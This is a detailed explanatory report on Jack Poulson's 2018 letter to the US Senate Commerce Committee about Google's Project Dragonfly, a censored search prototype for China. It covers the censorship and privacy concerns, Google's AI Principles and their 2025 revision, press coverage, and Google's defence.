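# Jack Poulson's 2018 letter to the US Senate Commerce Committee on Google's Project Dragonfly

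## Project Dragonfly and the events that led to the letter

On 24 September 2018, Jack Poulson, a research scientist who had left Google about three weeks earlier, wrote to the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation about Project Dragonfly. Dragonfly was Google's internal name for a prototype search app for China that would follow the Chinese government's censorship rules. Most of what the public knew about it came from leaked documents and anonymous employees. Poulson confirmed several details under his own name, told the senators that the project broke Google's published commitments on artificial intelligence, and asked them to raise it with the company at a hearing two days later. The committee printed his letter in the hearing's official record.

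### Google's first censored search engine

Google had previously run a censored search engine in China, from 2006 to 2010. It defended the service by arguing that filtered results would help Chinese users more than no results. At a hearing in February 2006, however, members of the House International Relations Committee called the company a "functionary of the Chinese government", as the news site The Intercept noted in its first report on Dragonfly. Representative Chris Smith, alluding to Google's motto "don't be evil", said the company had become evil's accomplice.

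Google ended the service after hackers broke into its systems and targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It cited the attack, along with the Chinese government's efforts to limit free speech and block websites, when it stopped censoring its results in March 2010 and moved Chinese search off the mainland. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who spent part of his childhood in the Soviet Union, said he saw "earmarks of totalitarianism" in China's censorship and its surveillance of dissidents. Human rights groups welcomed the withdrawal and treated it as a commitment, so many of the questions in 2018 were about what had changed since 2010.

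China had tightened its controls with a 2016 cybersecurity law that requires internet companies to censor what their users post. Chinese law also requires companies to keep Chinese users' data inside the country and to assist the security agencies. At Google, Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had stepped back from running the company. Sundar Pichai, chief executive since October 2015, told a conference in June 2016 that "we want to be in China serving Chinese users". By then, more than 750 million people in China were online. The Intercept gave the new leadership and the potential revenue as likely reasons for the reversal, but this was the reporter's inference and was not stated in the leaked documents.

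### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The commitments that Poulson later accused Google of breaking came out of a dispute over its work for the US military. In March 2018 news broke that Google had a contract with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and a dozen engineers resigned, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company's Secret, Censored Search Engine*. In June Google announced that it would leave Maven when the contract expired in 2019. It also published its AI Principles, a set of commitments that included a list of uses it would not pursue, including technology whose purpose goes against accepted principles of human rights.

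Dragonfly was more than a year old at that point, and few people at Google knew about it. The employees who had won the argument over Maven and accepted the AI Principles as part of the settlement learned of the project two months later, and many of them thought it was incompatible with those principles.

### The Intercept's report of 1 August 2018

The Intercept revealed Dragonfly on 1 August, citing documents marked "Google confidential" and people familiar with the plans. Work had begun in spring 2017 and sped up after Pichai reportedly met Wang Huning, a senior Communist Party official, in China that December. Google had built an Android app, with versions called "Maotai" and "Longfei", and had shown it to Chinese officials. It could launch the app within six to nine months if those officials approved.

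The app would identify websites blocked by China's national firewall, such as the BBC and Wikipedia, and remove them from the first page of results, with a notice that some results might be missing because of legal requirements. It would return no results for certain sensitive words and phrases. The same blacklists would also apply to image search, spell check and search suggestions. Google planned to run the service as a joint venture with an unnamed partner, presumably a Chinese company. This arrangement later became important in the dispute over privacy because it raised the question of who else could see what people searched for.

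Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about Dragonfly. Managers responded to the report by cutting off staff access to documents about the project, and the press office said only that the company did not comment on "speculation about future plans".

### Senators, employees and rights groups

The first formal challenge came from Congress on 3 August, two days after the report, when six senators wrote to Pichai. Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, led the group, which also included Robert Menendez, Tom Cotton, Ron Wyden and Cory Gardner. Warner's office published the full letter, which consists largely of questions, in *Warner, Colleagues Raise Concerns about Google's Reported Plan* (2018). The senators asked whether Google was building a censored search engine, whether a Chinese partner was involved, and what had made the company comfortable with a censorship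 regime it had withdrawn from in 2010. They asked which blacklist Google was using and whether it would refuse to censor any word. They also asked whether it would give individual users' search histories to the Chinese authorities, and how confident it was that a local partner would respect any protections Google put in place.

Inside Google, the employees' main response was a petition. A "Code Yellow", in the company's engineering jargon, is a standard procedure for a business-critical problem that cuts across several teams: an executive takes responsibility, the group writes down what it must fix before it can close the matter, and anyone interested gets at least weekly updates. The petitioners asked for a Code Yellow on ethics and transparency, with four measures:

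- an ethics review structure that includes rank-and-file employees;
- ombudspeople, with employees having a real say in who they are;
- enough openness about projects for each employee to make an ethical choice about what to work on;
- published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and a cloud project called Airgap GCP against the AI Principles, and regular reports on any new area of concern.

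Roughly 1,400 people had signed the petition by the middle of August. The Intercept reported that some of the organisers had also led the Maven protest. The petition did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly. Two employees who circulated it explained in an email that opposing one dubious project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", and that it only worked if employees heard about the projects. The organisers objected that Google had adopted the AI Principles but continued Dragonfly in secret, and they argued that principles did little without a process to back them up.

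Hundreds of Google employees shared an essay by Brandon Downey, a former engineer at the company who said he had worked on its 2006 search engine for China. Downey apologised for his part in it and asked Google not to repeat the mistake.

On 28 August, 14 human rights organisations and four individual experts sent Pichai an open letter. The organisations included Amnesty International, Access Now, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch (2018), which published the text. They asked Google to reaffirm its 2010 commitment not to provide censored search in China, to disclose its position on Chinese censorship and any steps it was taking to protect users of Dragonfly and its other Chinese apps, and to guarantee protection for whistleblowers and other employees who spoke out. Given Chinese law, they found it difficult to see how Google could run a search engine in China without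 a high risk of contributing to human rights violations. They were more worried about a phone app than a website because apps give access to very sensitive data.

Google had told Amnesty International in August that it could not answer questions about Dragonfly because the reports were based on leaks. The signatories replied that the source of the information made no difference to its effect on people's rights. Google wrote back to them on 26 October, a month after the Senate hearing. In December the groups protested in Access Now's *Open Letter* (2018) that the company had still not addressed their concerns.

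### The Global Network Initiative

The rights groups, and later Poulson, cited a promise that Google had made long before its AI Principles. Google belongs to the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies, rights groups and academics whose members commit to protect free expression and privacy against government demands. When a government tells a member company to remove content or restrict access to information in ways that conflict with international standards, the company is supposed to "respect and work to protect" its users' freedom of expression. The rights groups also cited a commitment to examine the human rights consequences before entering a market or developing a new service.

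Members also accept independent assessment, overseen by a board drawn from the different kinds of member. Cynthia Wong, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, sat on that board in 2018 while publicly criticising Dragonfly. An outside body therefore had formal standing to ask Google how a blacklist could be consistent with its promises, but the public could not see whether it did. According to The Intercept, Google had been in touch with the Initiative in August, but the Initiative would not discuss those exchanges. Its executive director, Judith Lichtenberg, said only that all members must apply the principles wherever they operate.

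### Jack Poulson's resignation

Poulson was 32 and had joined Google in May 2016 after working as an assistant professor of mathematics at Stanford. He was a senior research scientist in the Research and Machine Intelligence division, where one of his main tasks was to make search more accurate across many languages. He was not on the Dragonfly team and, like most of his colleagues, learned of the project from the press on 1 August. But his specialty, which the company called "international query analysis", was close enough to Dragonfly that Google could have built his work into the Chinese app without telling him, as The Intercept noted when it reported his resignation.

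Poulson spent the first weeks of August asking his managers for an official explanation, and he also looked at the code. Google lets most of its engineers read most of its source code. The Dragonfly team had closed off much of its own, but Poulson later wrote in an essay for The Intercept (2018) that employees found revealing pieces elsewhere and shared links to them. In his letter to the Senate, he could therefore describe what was in the code and what colleagues were discussing, but he had no part in the decisions behind the project.

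Poulson thought a company-wide meeting in mid-August produced no substantive answer, so he gave two weeks' notice in a six-page document. He circulated it on 20 August on a network open to most of the company. Some colleagues urged him to wait because Google might still drop the plan. He reasoned that once Google had decided, he would have no chance of changing the decision, "whereas if I resign beforehand, then there's some chance of impact".

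He wrote in the document that he had to resign to avoid "contributing to, or profiting from, the erosion of protection for dissidents", and warned that other governments would use Google's concessions in China to press their own demands. He later described this as the letter's central thesis in an interview with Taghabon (2018), in *Google and Censorship*. Some colleagues from mainland China had told him that people who were not Chinese citizens should have no say in the matter, and he responded by pointing to the precedent Google would set. If an American company would give up something as unambiguous as human rights activism at a government's request, he argued, it was hard to believe it would protect more contested causes, such as labour organising, anywhere else. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company's secretive China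 search project*, he also urged executives to meet the Code Yellow demands, and the petition had more than 1,700 signatures by September.

During his notice period, Poulson met increasingly senior managers, ending with Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Poulson's is the only account of their conversation. He said Dean argued that Google would censor only a small number of queries and compared Chinese surveillance to secret US warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Poulson left on 31 August. He believed he was one of about five people to resign over Dragonfly.

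Poulson had not planned to talk to reporters. He wrote that he changed his mind because of an interview in which John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company Alphabet, remarked that there are forms of censorship virtually everywhere in the world. Poulson went public in mid-September and, with Google still saying almost nothing about the project, wrote to the Senate.

### A hearing about consumer privacy

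The hearing Poulson wrote to was about consumer data privacy, not China. John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, called it after a year that included the Equifax data breach, the Cambridge Analytica affair at Facebook and new privacy laws in Europe and California. In his opening remarks, which appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Safeguards for Consumer Data Privacy* (2025), Thune said that he did not intend "a gotcha hearing" and that the question was no longer whether the country needed a federal privacy law but what shape it should take.

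All six witnesses came from industry. Google sent Keith Enright, its chief privacy officer, and the others represented AT&T, Amazon, Apple, Twitter and Charter Communications. On 19 September, 28 consumer and privacy organisations had written to Thune to object that he had invited no consumer representatives, and that a panel of companies would almost guarantee a narrow discussion of the policies companies preferred. Thune acknowledged the "angst" over the panel when he opened the hearing, and promised a second hearing in early October with privacy advocates. Neither hearing had an obvious place for a former employee who wanted to talk about a search engine in China, and Poulson made his case by e-mail.

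Still, senators had few other chances to question Google about Dragonfly. Earlier in September Pichai had refused to appear before the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members would have asked him about the project. Enright handled privacy, not China strategy, but he would be answering questions in public, and Cory Gardner, one of the six senators who had written to Pichai in August, sat on the Commerce Committee.

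## What Poulson told the senators and what he asked them to do

Poulson's letter is on pages 91 and 92 of the official hearing record. He addressed it to Thune and to Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, and began by quoting Thune's remark that consumers deserve "clear answers and standards on data privacy protection". Poulson added that the public needed oversight of the systems companies build on that data, which let him bring up a search engine for China at a hearing about consumer privacy.

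Poulson wrote that he had resigned after "a pattern of unethical and unaccountable decision making" by Google's leaders, which culminated in their refusal to disclose information about Dragonfly. He accused the company of contradicting its AI Principles and noted that Dragonfly was well under way when Google published them. He then listed four of the project's components that he found most disturbing and said he was directly verifying them in the letter.

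### The four details

Poulson wrote that Google had built a prototype interface that would let a Chinese joint venture company look up a user's search queries by phone number. Sources told The Intercept that the system would also track users' movements, IP addresses, devices and the links they clicked (*Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act*, 2018). Poulson did not write that the police would have access to the interface. But Chinese law requires companies to assist the security agencies, so an officer who had a journalist's or an activist's number could have requested that person's searches from the joint venture without dealing with Google in the United States.

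Poulson also confirmed an extensive blacklist, which he said Google had developed in line with the Chinese government's demands. It included "human rights" in English, the Mandarin for "student protest" and "Nobel prize", and many phrases mentioning Xi Jinping or other Communist Party figures. The Intercept (2018) had reported that the app would show no results for a blacklisted query. "Nobel prize" was presumably listed because Liu Xiaobo, a jailed Chinese dissident, won the peace prize in 2010. If the filter caught the phrase wherever it appeared, a student looking up the physics laureates would have found nothing. Blocking the phrases about Xi would have limited what people could find out about their own government.

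A blacklisted search would have returned a visibly empty page, but the air quality code would have shown users readings drawn only from data the Chinese government had approved. In his later essay for The Intercept, Poulson wrote that the data came from an unnamed source in Beijing and that the restriction put people's health at risk. China's authorities have a history of manipulating pollution figures, as The Intercept pointed out, so a parent deciding whether a child should play outside might have seen a falsely low reading and had no reason to doubt it. The code would have affected even people who had no interest in politics and never typed a forbidden phrase. Poulson did not show that the approved figures were false.

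The last item on his list was "a catastrophic failure of the internal privacy review process", and one of the reviewers had described that process as "actively subverted". In a privacy review, Google checks how a product collects, uses and shares personal data. Legal, privacy and security teams have to examine every new product before launch, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). For Dragonfly, the privacy and security teams wanted to know whether the system could withstand hackers, including those working for governments, whether users would control their own data, and whether people might unintentionally reveal information about themselves.

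Poulson did not explain in the letter what had gone wrong. Sources told The Intercept that the reviewers had approved parts of the code after hearing that it did not involve user data. When the reviewers looked again in August, after the press had exposed the project, they found that it did, and they felt that the Dragonfly team had seriously and purposely misled them. This matters especially for the phone number interface, which was the kind of feature the reviewers were supposed to catch.

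### The footnote on the 2011 FTC settlement

Poulson attached a footnote to the item about the privacy review. Gizmodo omitted the footnote when it published the letter, so its readers missed the only passage about a legal obligation Google had to an American regulator.

Google had developed its privacy review, Poulson wrote, after years of privacy failures. The company had collected the contents of people's wifi traffic, and it had registered users for Google Buzz, a social network it launched in 2010, without their consent. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, charged that Google had used deceptive tactics and violated its own privacy promises when it launched Buzz. The two sides settled in 2011. Poulson summarised the settlement as three obligations:

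- Google must submit to an independent review of its privacy practices every two years;
- it must get users' consent whenever a change to its services means sharing more of their information;
- it must maintain a "comprehensive privacy program" for 20 years.

The third obligation is the most relevant to Dragonfly. In a reply to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, the FTC (2011) wrote that the programme had to address privacy risks in new products as well as existing ones. If developers could get code past the reviewers by misdescribing it, the FTC had reason to ask whether the programme worked, even though Dragonfly had not launched.

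The consent rule supports Poulson's argument less, because he described it too broadly. According to *Google-FTC Settlement Demonstrates the Privacy Risks of Generating Buzz*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, Google needed opt-in consent for new sharing with a third party only if the sharing both departed from its stated practices and resulted from a new or changed product. If the app's terms had disclosed the Chinese partner's access from the first day, that access might not have counted as a departure from stated practices.

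Poulson only drew the senators' attention to the settlement. He did not accuse Google of violating it or discuss whether it protected users in China. The settlement was relevant to the senators because the Commerce Committee oversees the FTC and the settlement still had 13 years to run.

### How Poulson could know

Poulson did not tell the senators how he could verify anything about the project as an outsider to it. The record contains no code or documents to support the letter. He gave most of the explanation two months later in his essay for The Intercept, where he listed what employees had found in Google's source code: a blacklist, the air quality code and a link between searches and phone numbers.

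Other employees had the same kind of access. The Intercept (2019) later described a group of staff outside the project who monitored the code for the two Chinese apps and shared their findings on an internal messaging list. Poulson was working remotely from Toronto and wrote that he was disconnected from the internal organising against Dragonfly.

Poulson did not include the privacy review among the things he said employees had found in the code. He may well have been able to confirm that a reviewer called the process subverted, but he was relying on colleagues for the claim that anyone had subverted it, so "directly verify" is too strong for that item. The other items have smaller gaps. For example, an engineer can read a blacklist, but the list alone would not show what Chinese officials had demanded. In the essay, Poulson mentioned that Dragonfly linked searches to phone numbers, but not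 the interface that would let a Chinese company search them.

Poulson told the senators that other employees had already raised each of the four details inside Google "to no avail", and that staff had discussed many of them at length on internal mailing lists. As he understood it, such discussion had since become harder. He wrote that he could not speak for the employees who had raised the concerns, but that he shared their fear of the possible consequences.

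### The three requests

Before making his requests, Poulson described himself as part of a growing movement for transparency and accountability in the tech industry, and referred the senators to the Code Yellow petition for its goals. He wrote that 14 human rights organisations had endorsed the petition. In their open letter, the groups supported the employees who had spoken out and cited the petition as a sign that some staff found Google's ethical processes inadequate, but the letter did not endorse the petition or adopt its four measures.

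Poulson first asked the committee to call on Google's witness, chief privacy officer Keith Enright, to respond to the concerns in that open letter. Poulson thought Google should answer the groups because they agreed with one another. In an interview that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, he said he was offended that "no weight has been given to the human rights community having a ...". Enright could reasonably be expected to know about the user safeguards that the groups had asked Google to disclose. But he could easily decline to discuss a promise to stay out of Chinese search, because that was a decision for Google's chief executive.

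Poulson also asked the committee to find out how Google was meeting its privacy commitments under the AI Principles and the Global Network Initiative (GNI). This request suited the witness, Enright, much better. Under one of the seven objectives in the AI Principles, Google promised to give people "opportunity for notice and consent" and "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". A senator could have asked him what control a user in China would have if a partner company could look up searches by phone number. Senators could also have cited *The GNI Principles*, in which members agree that privacy is "a human right and guarantor of human dignity", and asked whether Google had examined Dragonfly's human rights consequences, as members commit to do for new services.

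Poulson wanted senators to ask about the privacy objective, but he did not claim that Google had broken it. He said Google had broken a separate commitment on human rights, but he did not ask the senators to put that accusation to Enright directly. It would come up only if Enright responded to the open letter, in which the rights groups had quoted the same commitment.

The third request was about future whistleblowers. Poulson wrote that Google's leaders had made it clear "both by word and by action" that they would clamp down on the kind of internal investigation that had brought Dragonfly to light. He gave no examples, but sources told The Intercept (2018) that after leaks from the August company-wide meeting, Google stopped letting remote employees watch such meetings on their own computers. They now had to watch in a designated room at a Google office, overseen by managers. *Jack Poulson*,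 a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, also quotes a remark he remembered from his exit interview, that Google could forgive his politics "as long as you don't do something unforgivable, like speaking to the press".

Poulson asked the committee to protect "the environment needed for future whistleblowers" by guaranteeing "ethical transparency and oversight across Silicon Valley". He did not name a bill, agency or legal protection. Senators could act on his other two requests by questioning Enright two days later, but this one would have needed legislation or a longer inquiry.

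### Whether Dragonfly broke the AI Principles

Poulson's main accusation was that Dragonfly "directly contradicts" Google's commitment not to "design or deploy" any technology whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of [. . .] human rights". He gave the senators very little argument for this, writing that rights groups, reporters, employees and the public all understood it to be true.

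The words he cut were "international law and". In the June 2018 text, Google said it would "not design or deploy AI in the following application areas" and listed four, the last of which was "Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Restoring the missing words doesn't weaken Poulson's case and arguably helps it, because the rights groups had argued that China's rules force companies to censor in a way that conflicts with international obligations on free expression, access to information and privacy. He also had nothing to hide here, as The Intercept had quoted the clause in full when it reported his resignation.

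He made a more important change outside the quotation marks, writing "any technology" where Google's promise was about AI. This matters because the AI Principles may not cover a search engine. Google defined AI in the Principles as "computer programming that learns and adapts". According to AIWI, the Dragonfly prototype used AI, as Google's ordinary search engine does. But the parts Poulson objected to did not need AI. A program can check a query against a list of forbidden phrases, or take air quality readings from a single source, without learning anything.

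Google could therefore have argued that the AI in Dragonfly only ranked web pages and that ordinary code did the censoring, but this would have been a weak defence because its pledge was to keep AI out of certain "application areas". A censored search engine that ranks its results with AI is an application of AI, even if the blacklist is a plain text file. Under the first of its seven objectives, Google had also written that it would use AI to make "high-quality and accurate information readily available", which is a fair description of a search engine. However, the same sentence ends with a promise to respect "cultural, social, and legal norms in the countries where we operate", which a defender of Dragonfly could have cited to justify following Chinese law.

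The word "purpose" is a bigger difficulty for Poulson, because the human rights pledge covered only a technology's purpose. Google could say that Dragonfly's purpose was to give people in China useful information, and that censorship was a condition of doing so. Some of Google's other pledges were broader. One ruled out technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm", subject to a weighing of benefits and risks, and the ban on weapons covered a technology's "principal purpose or implementation". On a strict reading of the human rights pledge, a product could contribute to violations and still comply, provided that Google had built it for some other reason.

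Poulson dealt with this by describing Dragonfly as a search engine "tailored to the censorship and surveillance demands" of China's rulers. Access Now's *Response to Google on Project Dragonfly, China and Human Rights* (2018), an open letter from dozens of organisations, went further and called the product "purpose-built to undermine" free expression and privacy. Poulson's argument is much stronger when applied to particular components than to Dragonfly as a whole. The app would have answered many harmless questions, so its overall purpose is open to dispute. But the blacklist's only function was censorship, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a Chinese company to look up a named person's searches by phone number.

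Poulson could have avoided this problem by citing another Google pledge, not to use AI in technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", whatever their overall purpose. That pledge closely fits the phone number interface. Poulson had cited it in his resignation letter, according to AIWI, but he left it out of his Senate letter.

Google's pledge covered design as well as deployment, so Dragonfly's status as a prototype does not excuse the company. Access Now and its co-signatories included the words "design or deploy" in their letter for this reason and added the emphasis themselves. Google also could not easily argue that the project came before the pledge, because it had described the AI Principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", and the Dragonfly team kept developing the app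 after June 2018.

### The 2025 revision of the AI Principles

A PDF of Google's 2018 *AI Principles* ends the list of applications the company would not pursue with a note that the list "may evolve". On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list, including the pledges on human rights and surveillance.

The revised *AI Principles* still contain the phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but Google now uses it to describe an aim. The company promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its AI with those principles, as well as with user goals and social responsibility. The privacy objective is now just "Promoting privacy and security", in a line that also covers intellectual property. Google no longer mentions notice, consent or control over data there.

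In *Responsible AI*, a post published the same day, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. It argued that democracies should lead, guided by values that include respect for human rights. Google also said its work would "stay consistent with" the same principles of international law and human rights, and that it would assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. Two weeks later, Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Pichai to ask why Google had made the change. In their letter, which Senator Markey's office (2025) published, they complained that the post did not mention that Google had removed its earlier commitments.

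Richardson and King (2026) wrote in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* that Google was still applying its AI Principles. The human rights wording was unchanged in a copy of the page that the monitoring site ConductAtlas captured in September 2026. Someone in Poulson's position could no longer point to a kind of product that the AI Principles rule out. They would have to show that Google's oversight or due diligence had been inadequate, which would require knowing what had happened inside its reviews.

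## How the press covered the letter and how Google defended its plans

The first reports on Poulson's letter came out on 25 September 2018, the day before the hearing. Over the next three days, each outlet emphasized a different part of the letter. The Intercept stressed the privacy review, and the BBC's *Ex-Google employee warns of 'disturbing' China plans* took its headline from Poulson's description of Dragonfly's components. Gizmodo focused on the AI Principles, the Guardian on the narrow scope of the hearing, and Breitbart on the call for oversight of Google.

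Gizmodo, the BBC and MediaPost (*Former Google Scientist Asks Senators For Answers On China Censorship Search Project*) based their reporting on Dragonfly's features on the letter. The Intercept and The New York Times also had their own sources, who described what had gone wrong in the privacy review.

Some of the coverage contained errors that change the story. Employees wrote their petition against Dragonfly because of the 1 August report that revealed it, as The Intercept (2018) explained at the time. Gizmodo reversed the order, writing that the project became public after nearly 1,400 employees signed an open letter against it. This makes the petitioners sound like insiders who exposed the project, but most of them had known nothing about it, and the secrecy was one of their main complaints.

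According to the BBC, Poulson said that Google's efforts as a whole were a "catastrophic failure" of its privacy policies and went against its assurances to an American regulator. In the letter, he used that phrase only for the privacy review, and he cited the 2011 FTC settlement without accusing Google of breaking it. Readers of the BBC's version would have missed his most specific complaint, which was about a process that the FTC could investigate. MediaPost dated the first reports of the letter to mid-September, before Poulson had written it, probably because it confused the letter with his resignation, which became news then.

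Poulson's letter gave critics a named source to cite. In December, Access Now and dozens of other groups wrote to Google, citing his letter and The Intercept's reporting as evidence for the blacklist and the phone number link. The two sources may overlap because Google employees had been telling each other what they found in the code.

### What reporters learned about the privacy review

Poulson had told the senators that the privacy review failed but had not explained how. The Intercept's sources said that reviewers had approved code after hearing that it involved no user data, and later felt that the engineers who built the app had misled them.

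Conger (2018) reported something similar in The New York Times on 26 September, citing two people familiar with the process. Several reviewers said they had approved parts of the code without fully understanding the project or what it meant for privacy. They felt that the Dragonfly team had withheld relevant information, and they got no answers when they asked about the review process.

Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones. Their accounts are good evidence that reviewers approved code they did not understand, but weaker evidence that anyone meant to deceive the reviewers. Dragonfly's managers kept its teams apart, so an engineer could have described a piece of code wrongly because they did not know how the rest of the system would use it.

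In November, Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who had spent 14 years at Google, told The Intercept that the company had asked him in January 2017 to produce Dragonfly's privacy review. At a meeting the next month, executives disclosed that the system would depend on a Chinese partner with data centres probably in Beijing or Shanghai. Zunger warned the project's managers that people in China could face interrogation or detention if the authorities found out they had used Google to search for banned information.

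Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be "pro forma", according to Zunger. When Beaumont heard what the privacy and security teams planned to check, he allegedly replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

The teams, six to eight people in all, wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that Google would be expected to work as part of the Communist Party's policing and surveillance system. Zunger planned to present these findings to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. When the leaders met in late June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security team. He believed this was deliberate.

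Three other people who had worked on Dragonfly backed up Zunger's account of Beaumont's attitude. Zunger was open to a Google search engine for China, and said he hoped the company would fix the problems and build something of real value to people there. He left Google in 2017, so he could not say whether engineers later misled the people who reviewed the code, but his account supports the broader claim that management resisted the privacy review from the start.

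Google (2018) rejected that claim. Its 29 November statement said that it had consulted "many privacy and security engineers" on the project and that "we never short circuit the process". Any launch would depend on a final privacy review, and Dragonfly had never reached that stage. Heather Adkins, a director of security and privacy at Google, wrote on Twitter that she had worked on Dragonfly and "saw no sidelining whatsoever", according to a CNET story copied by MacSurfer, *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*. Caesar Sengupta, a Google vice president, also denied any sidelining. *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018), by The Intercept's reporter, points out that Sengupta mentioned working on Dragonfly but not helping to lead it.

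Adkins's denial deserves some weight because she spoke under her own name about work she had taken part in. The company's statement is a weaker answer, because Google could have consulted many engineers and still given some of them a false description of the code, and a final review that had not happened yet could not show whether the earlier ones had worked.

In December, The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) described another case in which the Dragonfly team bypassed the privacy staff. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that sent its visitors' searches to Baidu, the country's most popular search engine. Dragonfly engineers obtained large sets of these queries and checked which websites Google would return. They then used a tool called BeaconTower to find which of those sites China's firewall blocked, and built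 a list of thousands of banned websites.

Google's privacy staff should have reviewed any such use of people's searches, but they had no chance to and learned about it from the press. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google stopped the Dragonfly team from using the data. A Google spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to the news site MeriTalk.

### "Exploratory" and "not close to launching"

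Google did not respond to The Intercept's questions about Poulson's letter. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's work on search in China had been "exploratory" and that it was "not close to launching a search product". The company had already told the Chinese newspaper Global Times the same thing on 16 September, after reports that the prototype linked searches to phone numbers. A month earlier, Pichai had assured employees that the project had long been at an "exploration stage", according to two people who heard him and spoke to The Intercept (2018).

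Google made this defence most fully in its reply to the rights groups on 26 October. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, wrote that Google was considering various ways to serve people in China and had "built an internal product" to understand what search there might look like (Walker (2018), in *Response from Google to letter from human rights groups*). He said it was still unclear whether Google would or could launch such a product, and that it intended to confer with its partners in the Global Network Initiative and consider their feedback before any launch.

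Google had a reasonable argument. It couldn't release the app without the Chinese government's approval, which it did not have, and a company may need to build a prototype before it can judge whether a product is useful or acceptable.

But on 18 July, Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, had told the people working on the project that he hoped to launch in six to nine months, although he called the future "unpredictable", according to a transcript quoted by the South China Morning Post. He wanted a version that could be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". In late September, he told a BBC reporter that "all we've done is some exploration". After The Intercept published *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* (2018), the reporter suggested in the BBC's *Leak chips away at Google's secrecy on China* that Gomes had perhaps not been entirely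 forthcoming.

At the July meeting, Beaumont said that, trade talks aside, he was fairly confident of a "positive consensus" in the Chinese government to let Google return. Managers told staff that the main obstacle was the trade war between the United States and China, which had slowed the negotiations. One employee told The Intercept that the team had worked with "100 percent intention of launch from day one".

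Google's claim that no launch was close is easier to defend than its claim that the work was exploratory. Even in private, Gomes talked about being ready for an opening "if it ever comes", and the decision to launch was partly up to Beijing. But about 300 people were preparing a product for a target date, whether or not Google would be able to release it.

Poulson thought the launch date was almost irrelevant, because Google had promised not even to design such technology. He also worried that engineers who waited until a product was ready would object too late, because by then, he said in the interview excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, power has passed from them to "a small group of people". Walker's offer to consult before a launch would also come too late, because members of the Global Network Initiative commit to examine the human rights consequences of a new service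 before they develop it, and Google had already built this one.

### The benefits to people in China

On 31 August, Poulson's last day at Google, Pichai made a more positive case in his reply to the six senators who had written to him that month. He wrote that the company's tools could have "broad benefits inside and outside of China" and help people exchange information and learn, as The Intercept's *Google CEO Tells Senators That Censored Chinese Search Engine Could Provide* (2018) reported. He said Google was committed to free expression and privacy, and to respecting local laws. "We seek to strike the right balance in each context," he wrote, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Google Won't Tell Congress If It's Working With China on Censored Search*.

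Pichai did not explain what the right balance would be in China or use the word "censorship". He did not answer nine specific questions from the senators, including one about which blacklist Google was using, and said the company was not in a position to give detailed answers. Mark Warner, who had led the group, told The Intercept that he was "really disappointed" and that Google risked losing the trust of Congress and the public.

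Pichai was more specific at a Wired conference on 15 October, in his first public defence of the project. According to Wired's *Google’s CEO Says Tests of Censored Chinese Search Engine Turned Out Great*, he said internal tests had shown that Google could serve "well over 99 percent" of queries. He said that in many areas Google would also provide better information than people in China could already get, and gave cancer treatment as an example: "Today people either get fake cancer treatments or they actually get useful information." He also argued that Google's mission was to provide information to everyone, and that China had a fifth of the world's population.

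The cancer example is Google's best argument. Chinese search engines had to follow the same censorship rules, so a censored Google would not have taken away any information that people could find on Baidu. Someone with a serious illness might have found a better treatment, and would probably not have cared that the app blocked searches about Xi Jinping.

According to Poulson, Jeff Dean had told him in August that Google would censor only a small number of queries, an argument similar to Pichai's percentage. Poulson answered Pichai in his essay for The Intercept: "Human rights and basic political speech are not an ignorable edge case."

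The 99 percent figure is a poor measure of the harm. If 750 million people each made one search a day, blocking half a percent would affect 3.75 million searches. The figure also leaves out much of what Poulson objected to. A search for air quality would presumably count as one Google could serve, even if it returned only government-approved readings. The app would also have linked people's searches to their phone numbers, whether or not it censored the results.

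Censorship can also keep medical information from people who need it. In a letter to Pichai, the writers' organisation PEN America cited a Chinese drugmaker that had sold hundreds of thousands of inferior vaccines for children. Online censorship hampered reporting on the scandal, so parents found out later than they should have. A censored Google might have hidden a story like this one even if it gave good answers about cancer.

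Access Now and the other groups shared Poulson's worry about the precedent for other governments, and added that companies would find it harder to resist requests for user data. This is a prediction, and Google could have replied that it already followed local law in every country. But Pichai considered only the effect on Chinese users when he compared a censored Google with Baidu. Even John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company, said he did not know whether a censored service would be a net benefit to them. He added that anybody who does business in China "compromises some of their core values".

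### The comparison with American surveillance

According to Poulson, Dean also argued that Chinese surveillance resembled the secret warrants that American authorities obtain under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The comparison has some merit, because under both systems the authorities can get a person's data from a company without that person finding out, and Google already operated under the American one.

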